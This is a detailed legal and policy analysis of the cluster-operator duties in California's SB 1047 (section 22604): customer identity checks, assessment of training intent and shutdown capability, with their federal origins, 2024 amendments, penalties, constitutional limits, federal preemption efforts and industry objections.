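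Unlike the operators' clause, the developers' clause also names California's Government Operations Agency. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, that agency would have written binding rules for auditors and issued voluntary safety guidance for developers. It would not have been responsible for explaining what an assessment or a utilization was. Those questions would have gone to the Attorney General and the courts, unless a standards body answered them first.

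Subdivision (c) limited the effect on privacy by letting operators impose reasonable requirements on customers to avoid collecting personal information that the operators would not otherwise have collected. For example, an operator could require a corporate customer to give corporate contact details instead of a named person's, such as a shared mailbox and a switchboard number. The operator might also have required the customer's engineers to connect through a company gateway, so that the log showed the company's IP address rather than an employee's home IP address.

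This weakens the complaint in the CCIA letter that operators would have to collect "personally identifiable data", at least for customers that are companies. But an operator that accepted only corporate details might not have been able to name any person behind a customer, and even a shell company can have a mailing address. Subdivision (c) didn't require operators to protect privacy in this way, so each could have chosen how much information to collect.

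### What the operator did not have to do

Section 22604 did not require an operator to refuse a customer or report it to the state, even if the customer said it would train a covered model without a safety protocol. Banks must report suspected money laundering, so the comparison with banking holds for the identity checks but not for what the operator had to do afterward.

Unlike developers, operators would not have had to undergo audits, make regular filings or report anything by a deadline. They would not have had to register with the state or publish their policies. The state might not have known which companies considered themselves operators unless the Attorney General asked.

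The operator also did not have to inspect the customer's work. This protected the customer's trade secrets but left the assessment dependent on what the customer told the operator. Section 22604 did not even require the operator to check power use and network traffic, which can often show that thousands of chips are working on one job without revealing the data or the model.

The bill's whistleblower protections covered employees of developers and of their contractors and subcontractors. An operator's engineer who reported something alarming about a customer would have been protected only if the customer was a developer and the operator counted as its contractor.

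### One customer, two reservations

An invented case shows how the duties would have worked together. An operator called Tidewater runs a cluster of 110,000 H100s, enough to exceed the bill's speed threshold even in dense BF16. A startup called Larkspur asks to use 50,000 of them for 60 days.

Tidewater multiplies the number of chips by the hours and gets 72 million chip-hours. At 40% of full speed in BF16, that is about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth $144 million. Tidewater decides that Larkspur is a covered customer and opens a file.

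Larkspur provides its registered name, a shared mailbox and a switchboard number, and describes its purpose as training language models. It will pay by bank transfer from a foreign holding company's account. Tidewater records the account and checks that Larkspur exists. It would like to know who owns the holding company but doesn't ask, because the bill does not clearly require it to and the sales team is eager to close the deal.

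Tidewater asks Larkspur whether it intends to train a covered model, and the company says no. Larkspur plans to spend 35 days training one model with 6 × 10^25 operations and the other 25 days on small experiments. A Tidewater engineer confirms the arithmetic, and Tidewater records its assessment that Larkspur does not intend to train a covered model, along with the reasons. A stricter operator would have gotten the plan in writing, along with a promise to report any change.

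Once the reservation begins, Tidewater logs the addresses from which Larkspur's engineers connect. It has already tested a command that can stop all 50,000 chips within minutes. On day 40 its technicians notice that the chips still seem to be working on a single job, which should have ended on day 35. Section 22604 does not require Tidewater to reassess a customer in the middle of a reservation, or to report what its technicians saw.

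Tidewater writes to Larkspur and gets a vague reply. It could shut the job down, but the bill doesn't specify whether it should. The remaining 20 days are worth $48 million, and Larkspur might sue for that and for the ruined training run. Tidewater leaves the chips running. On day 59 the run passes 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $140 million, and Larkspur has trained a covered model. Larkspur should have published a safety protocol before it started training. Tidewater's file still contains the wrong answer, but it has probably complied with section 22604.

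Three months later, Larkspur asks for the same number of chips for another 60 days. Because Larkspur is now a repeat customer, Tidewater has to validate the old details and make a new assessment before the work begins. Tidewater finds that Larkspur's switchboard number no longer works and that a different company will be paying, and it has to resolve both points or at least record what it did about them. Tidewater also knows how the last run went and would find it hard to defend an assessment that ignored this. Larkspur now admits that it intends to train a covered model. Tidewater changes the answer in its file to yes and is allowed to provide the chips.

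If Larkspur had signed a single 120-day contract, Tidewater could have argued that this was only one utilization, so it never had to ask again. If Larkspur had extended the first reservation on its last day, whether Tidewater had to ask again would have depended on whether an extension counts as a new utilization, which the bill does not specify. In each case, Tidewater would have had to keep its file for seven years, but nobody outside the company would have had to see it unless the Attorney General asked.

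## Where did the wording come from, and how did it change during 2024?

Much of section 22604 closely follows two federal executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reporting duties for large AI models and for the clusters that train them. SB 1047 combines a list of customer records that first appeared in Trump's order with a hardware definition from Biden's. Several ambiguities in the operators' duties come from this borrowing, and the legislature fixed only some of them during 2024.

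### The list of customer records

Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for American companies that rent out servers, storage and networks. The rules would require these companies to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened an account and to keep four kinds of record. The 8 April 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists the same four kinds in the same order.

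| Item | Executive Order 13984 | SB 1047, 8 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Foreign customers, with no minimum size | All customers using enough computing to train a covered model |
| Identity | Name, national identification number and address | "The identity" of the customer |
| Payment | Means and source, including bank, card, account and virtual currency wallet | The same |
| Contact | Email and telephone details used to verify identity | The same |
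| Connections | IP addresses used for access or administration, with dates and times | The same |
| Purpose | Not on the list | Business purpose for using the cluster |
| Confidentiality | Limits on third parties' access to the records | None |

The federal list of customer details is suited to identifying a hacker who rents a server for a few dollars, uses it in an attack and disappears. A card number or a virtual currency wallet may be the only trace such a customer leaves. SB 1047 called for the same details from customers spending tens of millions of dollars, who would be unlikely to pay by credit card.

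California's drafters left out the customer's name, national identification number and address. The address would at least have shown which country the customer claimed to be in.

The phrase "used to verify" also makes more sense in the federal order, which required providers to verify a customer's identity and, separately, to keep the contact details they had used to do so. California copied the recordkeeping requirement without the duty to verify, which is probably why it is hard to tell whether an operator had to verify a new customer's identity.

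The April text contains a more obvious copying error. It lists IP addresses and log-in times among the information an operator must obtain about a "prospective" customer, who has not logged in yet. The legislature fixed this on 5 June by moving the item into a separate duty to retain the addresses.

California's largest change was to cover American customers as well as foreign ones. A provider following the federal order first has to work out which customers are foreign, and a foreign government can try to avoid being identified by renting through a company registered in Delaware. SB 1047 would have covered the Delaware company anyway if it used enough computing. But it would not have covered a hacker with one server, the kind of customer Trump's order was meant to address, because one server is far below the California threshold.

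Section 4.2 of Biden's 2023 order had already connected customer checks with AI training. It required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which cloud providers would report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. It also repeated most of the list of customer records, applying it to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The California drafters probably took the whole list from this order, since their cluster definition comes from the same section. They replaced the report to the government with an assessment that the operator would keep on file.

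### The cluster definition

Section 4.2 of Biden's order applied to clusters whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and could together reach 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 repeats the networking and speed conditions almost word for word but omits the requirement that the machines be in one data center.

That omission could have decided whether the bill covered a cluster. Suppose a company has 30,000 H100s in each of two data centers and joins them with a fast link. In dense FP8, each half performs about 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^20. Neither half is large enough to meet the federal definition, but the two could count as one cluster under California's wording. The company could have argued that "data center networking" means the network inside a single site, but the word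 "transitively" and the instruction to construe the bill liberally weaken that argument.

The federal figures were also meant to be temporary, applying only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions for models and clusters. Biden's order required the department to do this and to update the conditions regularly. SB 1047 wrote the temporary cluster figures into the statute and gave no agency the power to update them.

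The order also used its definition of a large cluster to set a reporting requirement. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the federal government, whether or not they rented it out. SB 1047 had no such requirement, and its duties for cluster operators concerned their customers.

In January 2024, shortly before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The department had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order but left his own 2021 order in force. It apparently has not finalized the rule since.

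When the California legislature voted on SB 1047 in August 2024, the federal customer checks were still a proposal. An operator preparing for them could have reused much of the work for SB 1047, but would have had to extend the checks to its American customers and add the questions about purpose and intent.

### Twelve versions

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the introduced bill of 7 February to the enrolled text of 3 September. The bill covered operators by the 20 March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee described as putting duties on "those providing the computing power" as well as on developers. Section 22604 had the same wording on 16 May as on 8 April, so the Senate passed the bill on 21 May with the copying error still in place. The Assembly made all the changes to that wording.

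| Version | Changes affecting operators |
|---|---|
| 7 February to 8 April | By 8 April, section 22604 has the wording compared above |
| 16 April, 30 April and 16 May | No lasting change to section 22604 |
| 5 June | Keeping IP addresses becomes a separate duty; a covered model must now cost more than $100 million |
| 20 June | Intent to "deploy" becomes intent to "train"; the yearly check becomes a check before each use; the emergency shutdown becomes a shutdown of the resources a customer is using |
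| 3 July | The shutdown applies to "models under the customer's control" instead of "such customer's administered models" |
| 19 August | The pricing duty disappears; operators' records go only to the Attorney General |
| 19 or 22 August | Subdivision (c) on personal information arrives; operators must consider industry best practices and guidance from the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
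| 3 September | Enrolled text, with no further amendment |

### The amount of computing that triggered the duties

Section 22604 always applied to customers with enough computing to train a covered model, so each change to the definition of a covered model also changed which customers an operator had to check. In April, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or enough computing to match the expected performance of a 2024 model trained at that scale.

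The performance test would have been nearly impossible for an operator to apply. Training methods improve, so the computing needed to match a 2024 model falls over time, and a customer's reservation doesn't show the current figure. An operator would have had to forecast how efficiently the customer could train. The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), deleted this alternative and added the $100 million condition, so operators had to assess only the number of operations and their price.

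The amendments of 20 June then set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, which applied at 3 × 10^25 operations or more. Under the 5 June text, a model had stopped counting as a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing that had gone into the original. The fixed number meant that operators didn't need to know how someone else had trained a model years earlier, but it also created the argument for a trigger at 30% of the computing needed for training from scratch. The fine-tuning threshold had no cost condition at first, but the $10 million condition was in the bill by 19 August.

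### From "deploy" to "train"

Until June 2024, an operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, but the operator then had to assess whether the customer intended to "deploy" such a model. A company that trained a dangerous model on a rented cluster and ran it somewhere else could truthfully have denied that intention, while one that only ran a finished chatbot on the cluster would have had to report it.

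The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection corrected this in amendments it proposed for its 18 June hearing. The amendments were added to the bill two days later.

The June amendments also changed how often an operator had to repeat its checks. A customer making four separate 60-day reservations in a year would have needed one check under the yearly rule and four under the new one. This made the bill stricter for customers who made repeated short reservations and probably looser for the largest tenants, whose long contracts might have counted as a single use.

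A smaller edit removed the word "appropriate" from the duty to implement "appropriate written policies and procedures". This left the section without any general standard for how good an operator's policies had to be, although a court might have read one into it.

### From an emergency to a customer's machines

The earlier texts required an operator to be able to carry out "a full shutdown in the event of an emergency". At the time, full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device that a person controlled. The amendments of 5 June named cluster operators in that definition. Read literally, the definition would have required an operator to find every copy of a model on its machines, including copies in a customer's storage, which it could hardly do without searching the customer's files.

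The definition of 5 June also exempted models obtained under a license that the licensor granted to everyone on standard terms. This exception seems to have been meant for openly released models. An operator would not have needed the ability to stop a customer's copy of such a model, no matter how dangerous the customer had made it.

On 20 June the committee changed the duty to shutting down the resources a customer was using. This was much more practical, because an operator can switch off machines without knowing what is on them. The committee also removed the exception for standard licenses. But it redefined "full shutdown" in terms of models that a developer controls, with no mention of operators. The operators' section still used the term, and the mismatch remained in the enrolled text.

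The 3 July version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, changed the new phrase "such customer's administered models" to "models under the customer's control". This is easier to understand and broader, since the earlier phrase might have left out a model that a customer owned but paid someone else to run.

Removing the word "emergency" made the purpose of an operator's shutdown system less clear. Section 22604 never defined the word, but another part of the bill suggested what it meant. The early versions created a Frontier Model Division, a state office for AI safety, and required it to describe the kinds of AI incident likely to amount to a state of emergency and the responses a governor could then order. Until the June amendments removed this clue, an operator could reasonably have concluded that its shutdown system was for carrying out such an order.

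### The August amendments

In earlier versions of the bill, the planned Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General could both request operators' records. By 3 July, the bill also required operators to consider the division's guidance. In August, the legislature removed the division from the bill, leaving the Attorney General as the only office entitled to the records, and added the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to the bodies whose guidance operators had to consider. This eliminated the one state office that might have developed the expertise to explain to operators what an adequate assessment was.

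Subdivision (c), which let operators ask for corporate contact details instead of an individual's, is in the enrolled bill but not in the 3 July text. Between those versions, the legislature amended the bill only on 19 and 22 August, so it added the subdivision on one of those dates. Anthropic (2024) complained in a letter of 21 August that the amendments had not addressed its objection to the know-your-customer requirements, which is weak evidence for the later date. But Anthropic had wanted the whole section removed, so it might not have thought a privacy clause addressed its objection.

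Trump's order called for limits on who could see the records, but the drafters left these out when they copied the federal list. Subdivision (c) partly made up for the omission by allowing operators to collect less personal information, but it did not restrict what they did with the information they had.

### The duty to publish uniform prices

Until August, section 22605 also required operators to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" for access to the cluster and prohibited "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in deciding prices or access. Developers that sold access to covered models had the same duties for those models.

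The pricing duty would have applied to far more customers than section 22604, because an operator would have had to offer its published prices to everyone, including a customer renting eight chips. The price schedule was for "a given level of quality and quantity", so an operator could still have charged less per chip for a larger order if the schedule included the discount.

The bill would have made private deals harder. The largest customers negotiate multiyear contracts, and some cloud companies also invest in the AI developers that rent from them. A special price for one such developer would have been difficult to reconcile with a uniform price schedule. The bill allowed free or discounted access for public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research, but not for startups. Its findings, however, name both startups and academic researchers as groups that should have access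 to computing.

The section was loosely drafted. It made the operator's prices subject to "the developer's terms of service", a phrase that belongs in the duty on developers and makes little sense for a company renting out machines. The ban on unlawful discrimination added little to existing law, and the bill didn't define "noncompetitive activity".

The bill still contained the pricing duty on 3 July, when the legislature added breaches of it to a new list of unlawful acts. The duty had been removed by 19 August. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of that date skips from section 22604 to section 22606, as does the enrolled text. The deletion was therefore almost certainly among the amendments that Wiener accepted in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 15 August.

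The most likely reason is that Anthropic (2024) requested the change in a letter to that committee's chair on 23 July. Anthropic argued that uniform pricing was unrelated to preventing catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the markets for AI and cloud computing. The company also had a commercial interest, since it sold access to its models and would have had to publish prices for any that the bill covered. thezvi credits Anthropic with many of the committee's amendments, though not specifically with this one. Wiener may also have found the section easy to give up because the bill's safety requirements worked without it.

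The deletion removed one possible aid to operators, who could have used the published price schedules of every large operator to find the average market price of cloud computing. The $100 million condition still depended on that average after August, but the bill no longer required anyone to publish prices.

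## How would the duties have been enforced, and how far could a state reach?

Under section 22606, California's Attorney General could have sued an operator that breached section 22604. A court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. These are small sums for a company that rents out tens of thousands of AI chips. California also might not have been able to bind many such companies, because the largest clusters are in other states.

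### Penalties and other remedies

If a court imposed the maximum penalty for each of 100 related violations, the operator would owe $50,000 plus 99 times $100,000, or $9.95 million. The 101st would bring the total to $10.05 million, so the ceiling would apply and any further related violations would add nothing.

The bill doesn't define "related" or specify how to count violations. An operator with no policy might have committed one violation, or six (one for each thing the policy had to address), or one for every covered customer it failed to check. Few operators have many customers large enough to be covered, so an operator would have come near the ceiling only if a court had counted something more numerous, such as missing log entries.

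At $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 50,000 chips pays $100,000 an hour. The maximum penalty for a first violation equals half an hour of that rent, and the overall cap on penalties equals about four days of it. But the operator could have complied by using some staff time and kept the contract, so even a modest penalty could have made compliance worthwhile.

The ceiling applied only to civil penalties. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal costs. A judge could, for example, have ordered an operator to stop serving covered customers until it had a working shutdown system. Damages had no limit, but the Attorney General would have had to prove that the operator's breach caused a loss. That would have been difficult if the breach was a missing form, since an operator with perfect records could have served the same customer. California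 law allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. An operator might have been liable for them if it had invented its assessments, but not if it had merely forgotten to do them.

An operator might have tried to pass these costs on by making customers promise to reimburse it. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to someone in exchange for access to "a developer's products or services", but it did not mention an operator's services. Such a promise might therefore have been valid, unless a court decided that it violated the bill's separate ban on terms that burdened enforcement.

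The bill named nobody but the Attorney General to enforce section 22604, but it didn't clearly exclude others. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which sets the penalties under SB 53, requires an action "brought only by the Attorney General". SB 1047 lacks the word "only" and preserves remedies under other laws. One such law is California's unfair competition law, which lets local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money, sue over business practices that break another statute. A rival that lost a customer to a careless operator might have sued under this law, but it could have won an injunction but not damages, so private lawsuits would probably have been rare.

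### Could the developers' penalty have applied to an operator?

The bill set a much larger maximum penalty for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. By definition, training a covered model from scratch cost more than $100 million, so even the 10% maximum would have exceeded the $10 million ceiling on an operator's penalties.

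This clause was plainly written with developers in mind, but it doesn't mention them. It applies to "a violation", and section 22606 covers violations of the whole chapter, including section 22604. Section 22606 also let the Attorney General recover "all of the following", which suggests that one penalty did not rule out another. In the earlier example, Larkspur's training run on Tidewater's cluster cost about $140 million. If the model had begun attacking a hospital's computers and Tidewater had no way to stop it, the Attorney General might have asked for $14 million, or 280 times the maximum for an ordinary first violation.

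This clause is better read as excluding operators. Courts usually apply a specific provision over a general one, and the bill has a specific penalty for operators. That penalty's $10 million ceiling would mean little if the state could add $14 million for the same breach. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* supports this reading, since it lists operators under the $50,000 fines and reserves the penalties that depend on harm for "all other violations". Still, a missing shutdown system can threaten public safety, and a court might have thought $50,000 too little for it.

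An operator that relied on a summary could easily have misjudged the penalties it faced. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) listed the operators' duties in detail but gave only the percentage penalties and omitted the fixed amounts for operators.

### When would the duties have begun?

The enrolled text gives no date for section 22604, which contains the operators' duties. It sets 1 January 2026 for developers' yearly audits and the penalty for harmful violations, among other things. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported just before the Senate's final vote that operators would have to implement their policies on that date, but the text doesn't support this. Pillsbury also linked the date to audits, not operators.

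A California statute without its own starting date normally takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day waiting period. Governor Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign SB 1047. Ninety days after that deadline is 29 December, so the operators' duties would have begun on 1 January 2025.

Operators would have had about three months to prepare. The penalty for operators also had no delayed start date, so in 2025 the Attorney General could have sought a penalty from an operator with no customer policy, but not from a developer whose breach of its safety duties had caused a death. Injunctions and damages would have been available against both.

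### Clusters outside California

Section 22604 applied to "a person that operates a computing cluster", regardless of where the machines, operator and customer were. This matters because none of the seven very large sites counted earlier is in California. OpenAI's Abilene site is in Texas, both Colossus sites are in Tennessee, and the others are in New Mexico, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio.

The 2024 objections from CalChamber and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, about the federal government's role and privacy, mainly concerned policy. The arguments here about interstate reach and access to records are based on applying general law to the bill's text. No court has considered them in a case about SB 1047.

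California law sets the first limit on the bill's reach. The state's courts presume that a statute does not govern events outside California unless the legislature clearly intended it to, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Section 22604 does not express that intention. The bill's instruction to construe it liberally would have helped the Attorney General a little, but it doesn't mention geography.

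The federal Constitution also limits how far a state can reach. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer from this a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause: a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Section 22604 of SB 1047 treated local and out-of-state operators alike, so a challenger would have had to rely on its effects outside California.

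The leading case on such effects is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule and let the ban stand.

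*Ross* would have helped California defend section 22604 against the objection that it would impose costs on national companies, but that case concerned goods sold in California. An Iowa farmer could avoid the ban by selling pork elsewhere. If a Texas operator rents a Texas cluster to a New York company, nothing is sold in California. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices objected to an Illinois law because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state, and the Court in *Ross* treated California's pork law as a different kind of case. California almost certainly could not have bound the Texas operator.

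A Texas cluster with a California customer is a harder case. OpenAI, for example, is based in San Francisco and uses the Abilene site. The operator could have cited *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), in which the federal appeals court for California struck down a state rule that required Californians to pay artists a royalty when they sold art in other states. California could have replied that section 22604 regulated dealings with a customer inside the state, and that *Ross* had since made such challenges harder.

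| Cluster | Operator's headquarters | Customer | Could California have enforced section 22604? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any state | Any state | Very probably |
| Texas | Texas | California | Uncertain |
| Texas | California | New York | Uncertain; the operator might have written its policies in California |
| Texas | Texas | New York | Almost certainly not |

Courts can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Section 22604 would probably have passed this test, because its checks would have cost operators little. If a court had found the section invalid for some out-of-state clusters, the bill's severability clause would have kept it in force for the rest.

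SB 1047 might have affected practice beyond its legal reach. An operator with one cluster in California and several elsewhere might have found it simpler to check every large customer in the same way. *Ross* suggests that a state law is not invalid merely because companies respond this way.

### The Attorney General's access to records

The duty to give records to the Attorney General "upon request" raised a separate constitutional problem. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city ordinance under which hotel owners could be jailed for refusing to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that the ordinance violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The ruling left the duty to keep the registers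 in place.

Cloud operators are in a similar position to the hotels in *Patel*. In 2019 a federal judge in New York relied on that case to block a city ordinance that would have required Airbnb and another home-rental platform to hand over records about their hosts every month. The judge's reasoning suggests that the rule in *Patel* can protect an online company's business records as well as a hotel's register.

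California could have pointed out that section 22604 didn't authorize anyone to enter a building or arrest an operator. If an operator refused a request, the Attorney General would have had to sue, and a judge would have examined the request before imposing a penalty. But an operator that refused would still have risked a penalty of up to $50,000 if it lost. Under *Patel*, an operator must be able to object without that risk. The problem was probably easy to fix, because California's Attorney General can already issue subpoenas in investigations, and a company can contest a subpoena in court before complying. A judge could have read "upon request" to require a subpoena.

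The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 would have been a more specific obstacle. It generally prohibits companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to a government body without legal process or the customer's consent, so a simple request from the Attorney General would not have been enough. A subpoena is sufficient for a customer's name, connection times, network addresses and "means and source of payment", a phrase that also appears in section 22604. Other customer records, which would probably include the business purpose and the operator's assessment of what the customer planned to train, require a court order or a warrant.

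The federal act's effect would have depended on how a court read "records of actions taken." The act would rarely have applied under the narrower reading, which left out customer files, but under the wider one the state would have needed legal process for most of what it wanted. That conflict is another reason to prefer the narrower reading. An operator could also have avoided the conflict by having each customer consent to disclosure in its contract. The act might not have protected a customer that leased an entire cluster under a private deal, because the operator might not have been offering that service to the public.

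### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Section 22609, which made SB 1047 give way to federal law, would have mattered little in 2024, when there was little federal AI law. Since then, Congress and the White House have tried several times to override, or preempt, state AI laws.

The broadest was a committee draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), which would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". An operator could have argued that section 22604 regulates the rental of machines, not models, but this would have been risky, since the section applied only because of the models a customer might train. The question became moot on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

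President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It directed the U.S. Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws were to lose access to certain federal broadband funds. The order could not cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force would have needed a ground in the Constitution or federal law to defeat a clause like section 22604. Its strongest argument would probably have been that the clause affected out-of-state clusters.

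The order also called for legislation to override state AI laws, with an exception for otherwise lawful ones relating to "AI compute and data center infrastructure". Read literally, the exception would protect duties that a state places on cluster operators. But the same line mentions permitting reforms, so the drafters more likely meant laws about where companies build data centers and how those sites get power. The exception applies only to the proposed legislation, so it would not stop the task force from suing.

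So far the administration has achieved more through pressure than through court rulings. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier developers. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. The executive order had asked the commission to address state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. Section 22604 did not regulate outputs, so an argument about altered outputs would hardly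 affect it.

Whether a federal law would preempt a state's duties for cluster operators would depend on the wording of each proposal in Congress. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the provision as covering what a developer does before it releases a model. A duty to identify a cluster's operator or customers isn't obviously a rule about development. A duty to be able to shut down a training run comes closer, so a court might have found that part of section 22604 preempted and left the identification duty in force.

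The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a company that only rents out machines doesn't qualify. Some large operators, such as Amazon and Google, also train their own models, but identity checks on customers fall outside all three areas. A clause like section 22604 would therefore probably survive.

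It would be safer still under the revision Trahan outlined on 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, the chief executive of CCIA, an industry group, still argued for a "harmonized national approach", while the Utah bill's author objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the start of December, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws in general.

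Federal rules on access to computing power could affect an operators' clause more directly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese AI developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centers, and Lau and colleagues describe a bill that would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. An operator could usually comply with both such rules and a state's identity checks. A state law aimed only at Chinese customers would be more vulnerable, because the Supreme Court held in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) that federal sanctions on Burma displaced a Massachusetts law penalizing companies that did business there. It would have helped California that Section 22604 covered all customers, but a challenger could have quoted Senator Wiener's remark about "geopolitical adversaries" as evidence of a foreign-policy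 purpose.

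## Why did industry and civil-liberties groups object, and how strong were the objections?

A business coalition led by CalChamber, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the AI developer Anthropic criticised section 22604 in 2024. They objected that operators would have had to question their customers, keep files on them and be able to switch off their computing. Most of these objections look weak against the enrolled text. In some, the critics described wording that the legislature had already replaced, and in others they ignored how few customers the section would have covered. The better objections concerned gaps in the drafting, such as who counted as an operator and how the records would be protected.

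### Who objected, and what did they want?

| Organization | Date in 2024 | Position on the bill | Complaint about the operators' duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber's coalition | March to September | Opposed | Intrusive data collection, guesses about intent, a kill switch, lost customers |
| EFF | 26 March | Support if amended | Records open to the state for seven years, shutdown of lawful models |
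| Anthropic | 23 July | Support if amended | Duplicates federal rules and lies outside developer safety |
| Anthropic | 21 August | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Still in the bill, but probably manageable |

EFF and Anthropic both took a "support if amended" position, but they asked for different amendments. EFF (2024) asked the Senate to focus the bill on CalCompute, the proposed public cluster, which would have removed the operators' duties along with nearly everything else. Anthropic wanted to keep the developers' safety protocols and delete section 22604. The coalition opposed any version of the bill, and CalChamber (2024) told Governor Newsom in its September veto request that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it.

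None of the fourteen organizations that signed the September request, which included the National Venture Capital Association and the California Land Title Association, is a cloud company. The list of opponents that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) published in April doesn't name one either. Cloud companies could still have influenced the coalition through its members, since Amazon and Google, for example, belong to the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The coalition's letters don't show whether the complaints about section 22604 came from the companies that would have had to comply with it.

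Anthropic, by contrast, rented its computing from cloud companies, so it would have answered the questions as a customer and done little of the paperwork itself.

### Objections to an outdated text

The coalition used almost the same sentence about operators throughout the campaign. It was a fair summary of the bill in March, but the legislature later changed most of the provisions the sentence described.

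| Coalition's claim | Bill in March | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Operators must collect "personally identifiable data" | They had to obtain identity, contact and payment details | The same, but they could accept corporate contact details |
| Operators must predict whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model | They had to assess intent to deploy | They had to assess intent to train |
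| A kill switch must work "in the event of an emergency" | Operators had to be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency | They had to be able to stop the customer's computing, with no mention of an emergency |

On 20 June, the legislature replaced "deploy" with "train" and deleted the reference to an emergency. The old wording still appeared in CalChamber's news alert of 9 August, in its *Floor Alert* (a flyer urging legislators to vote against the bill later that month), and in the 6 September request for a veto. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), published in January after the bill had died, also contains the old wording.

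CalChamber said in January that the bill had been a "moving target" and that the constant changes made it hard to analyze. That is a reasonable excuse for a letter sent a few days after an amendment, but the change from "deploy" to "train" was eleven weeks old when the coalition wrote to the governor. Other parts of the August news alert were also out of date. CalChamber still described a "positive safety determination" that developers would make before training, which the legislature had already dropped, and placed the planned Frontier Model Division in the department it had been in before the June amendments. The coalition most likely copied its March text forward without checking it against the bill.

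The flyer also introduced a mistake. CalChamber's news alert had correctly said that operators had to build their kill switch, but the flyer and the veto request put that duty on "the developer". Developers had a separate shutdown duty with different limits, so a legislator who relied on the flyer could easily have confused the two.

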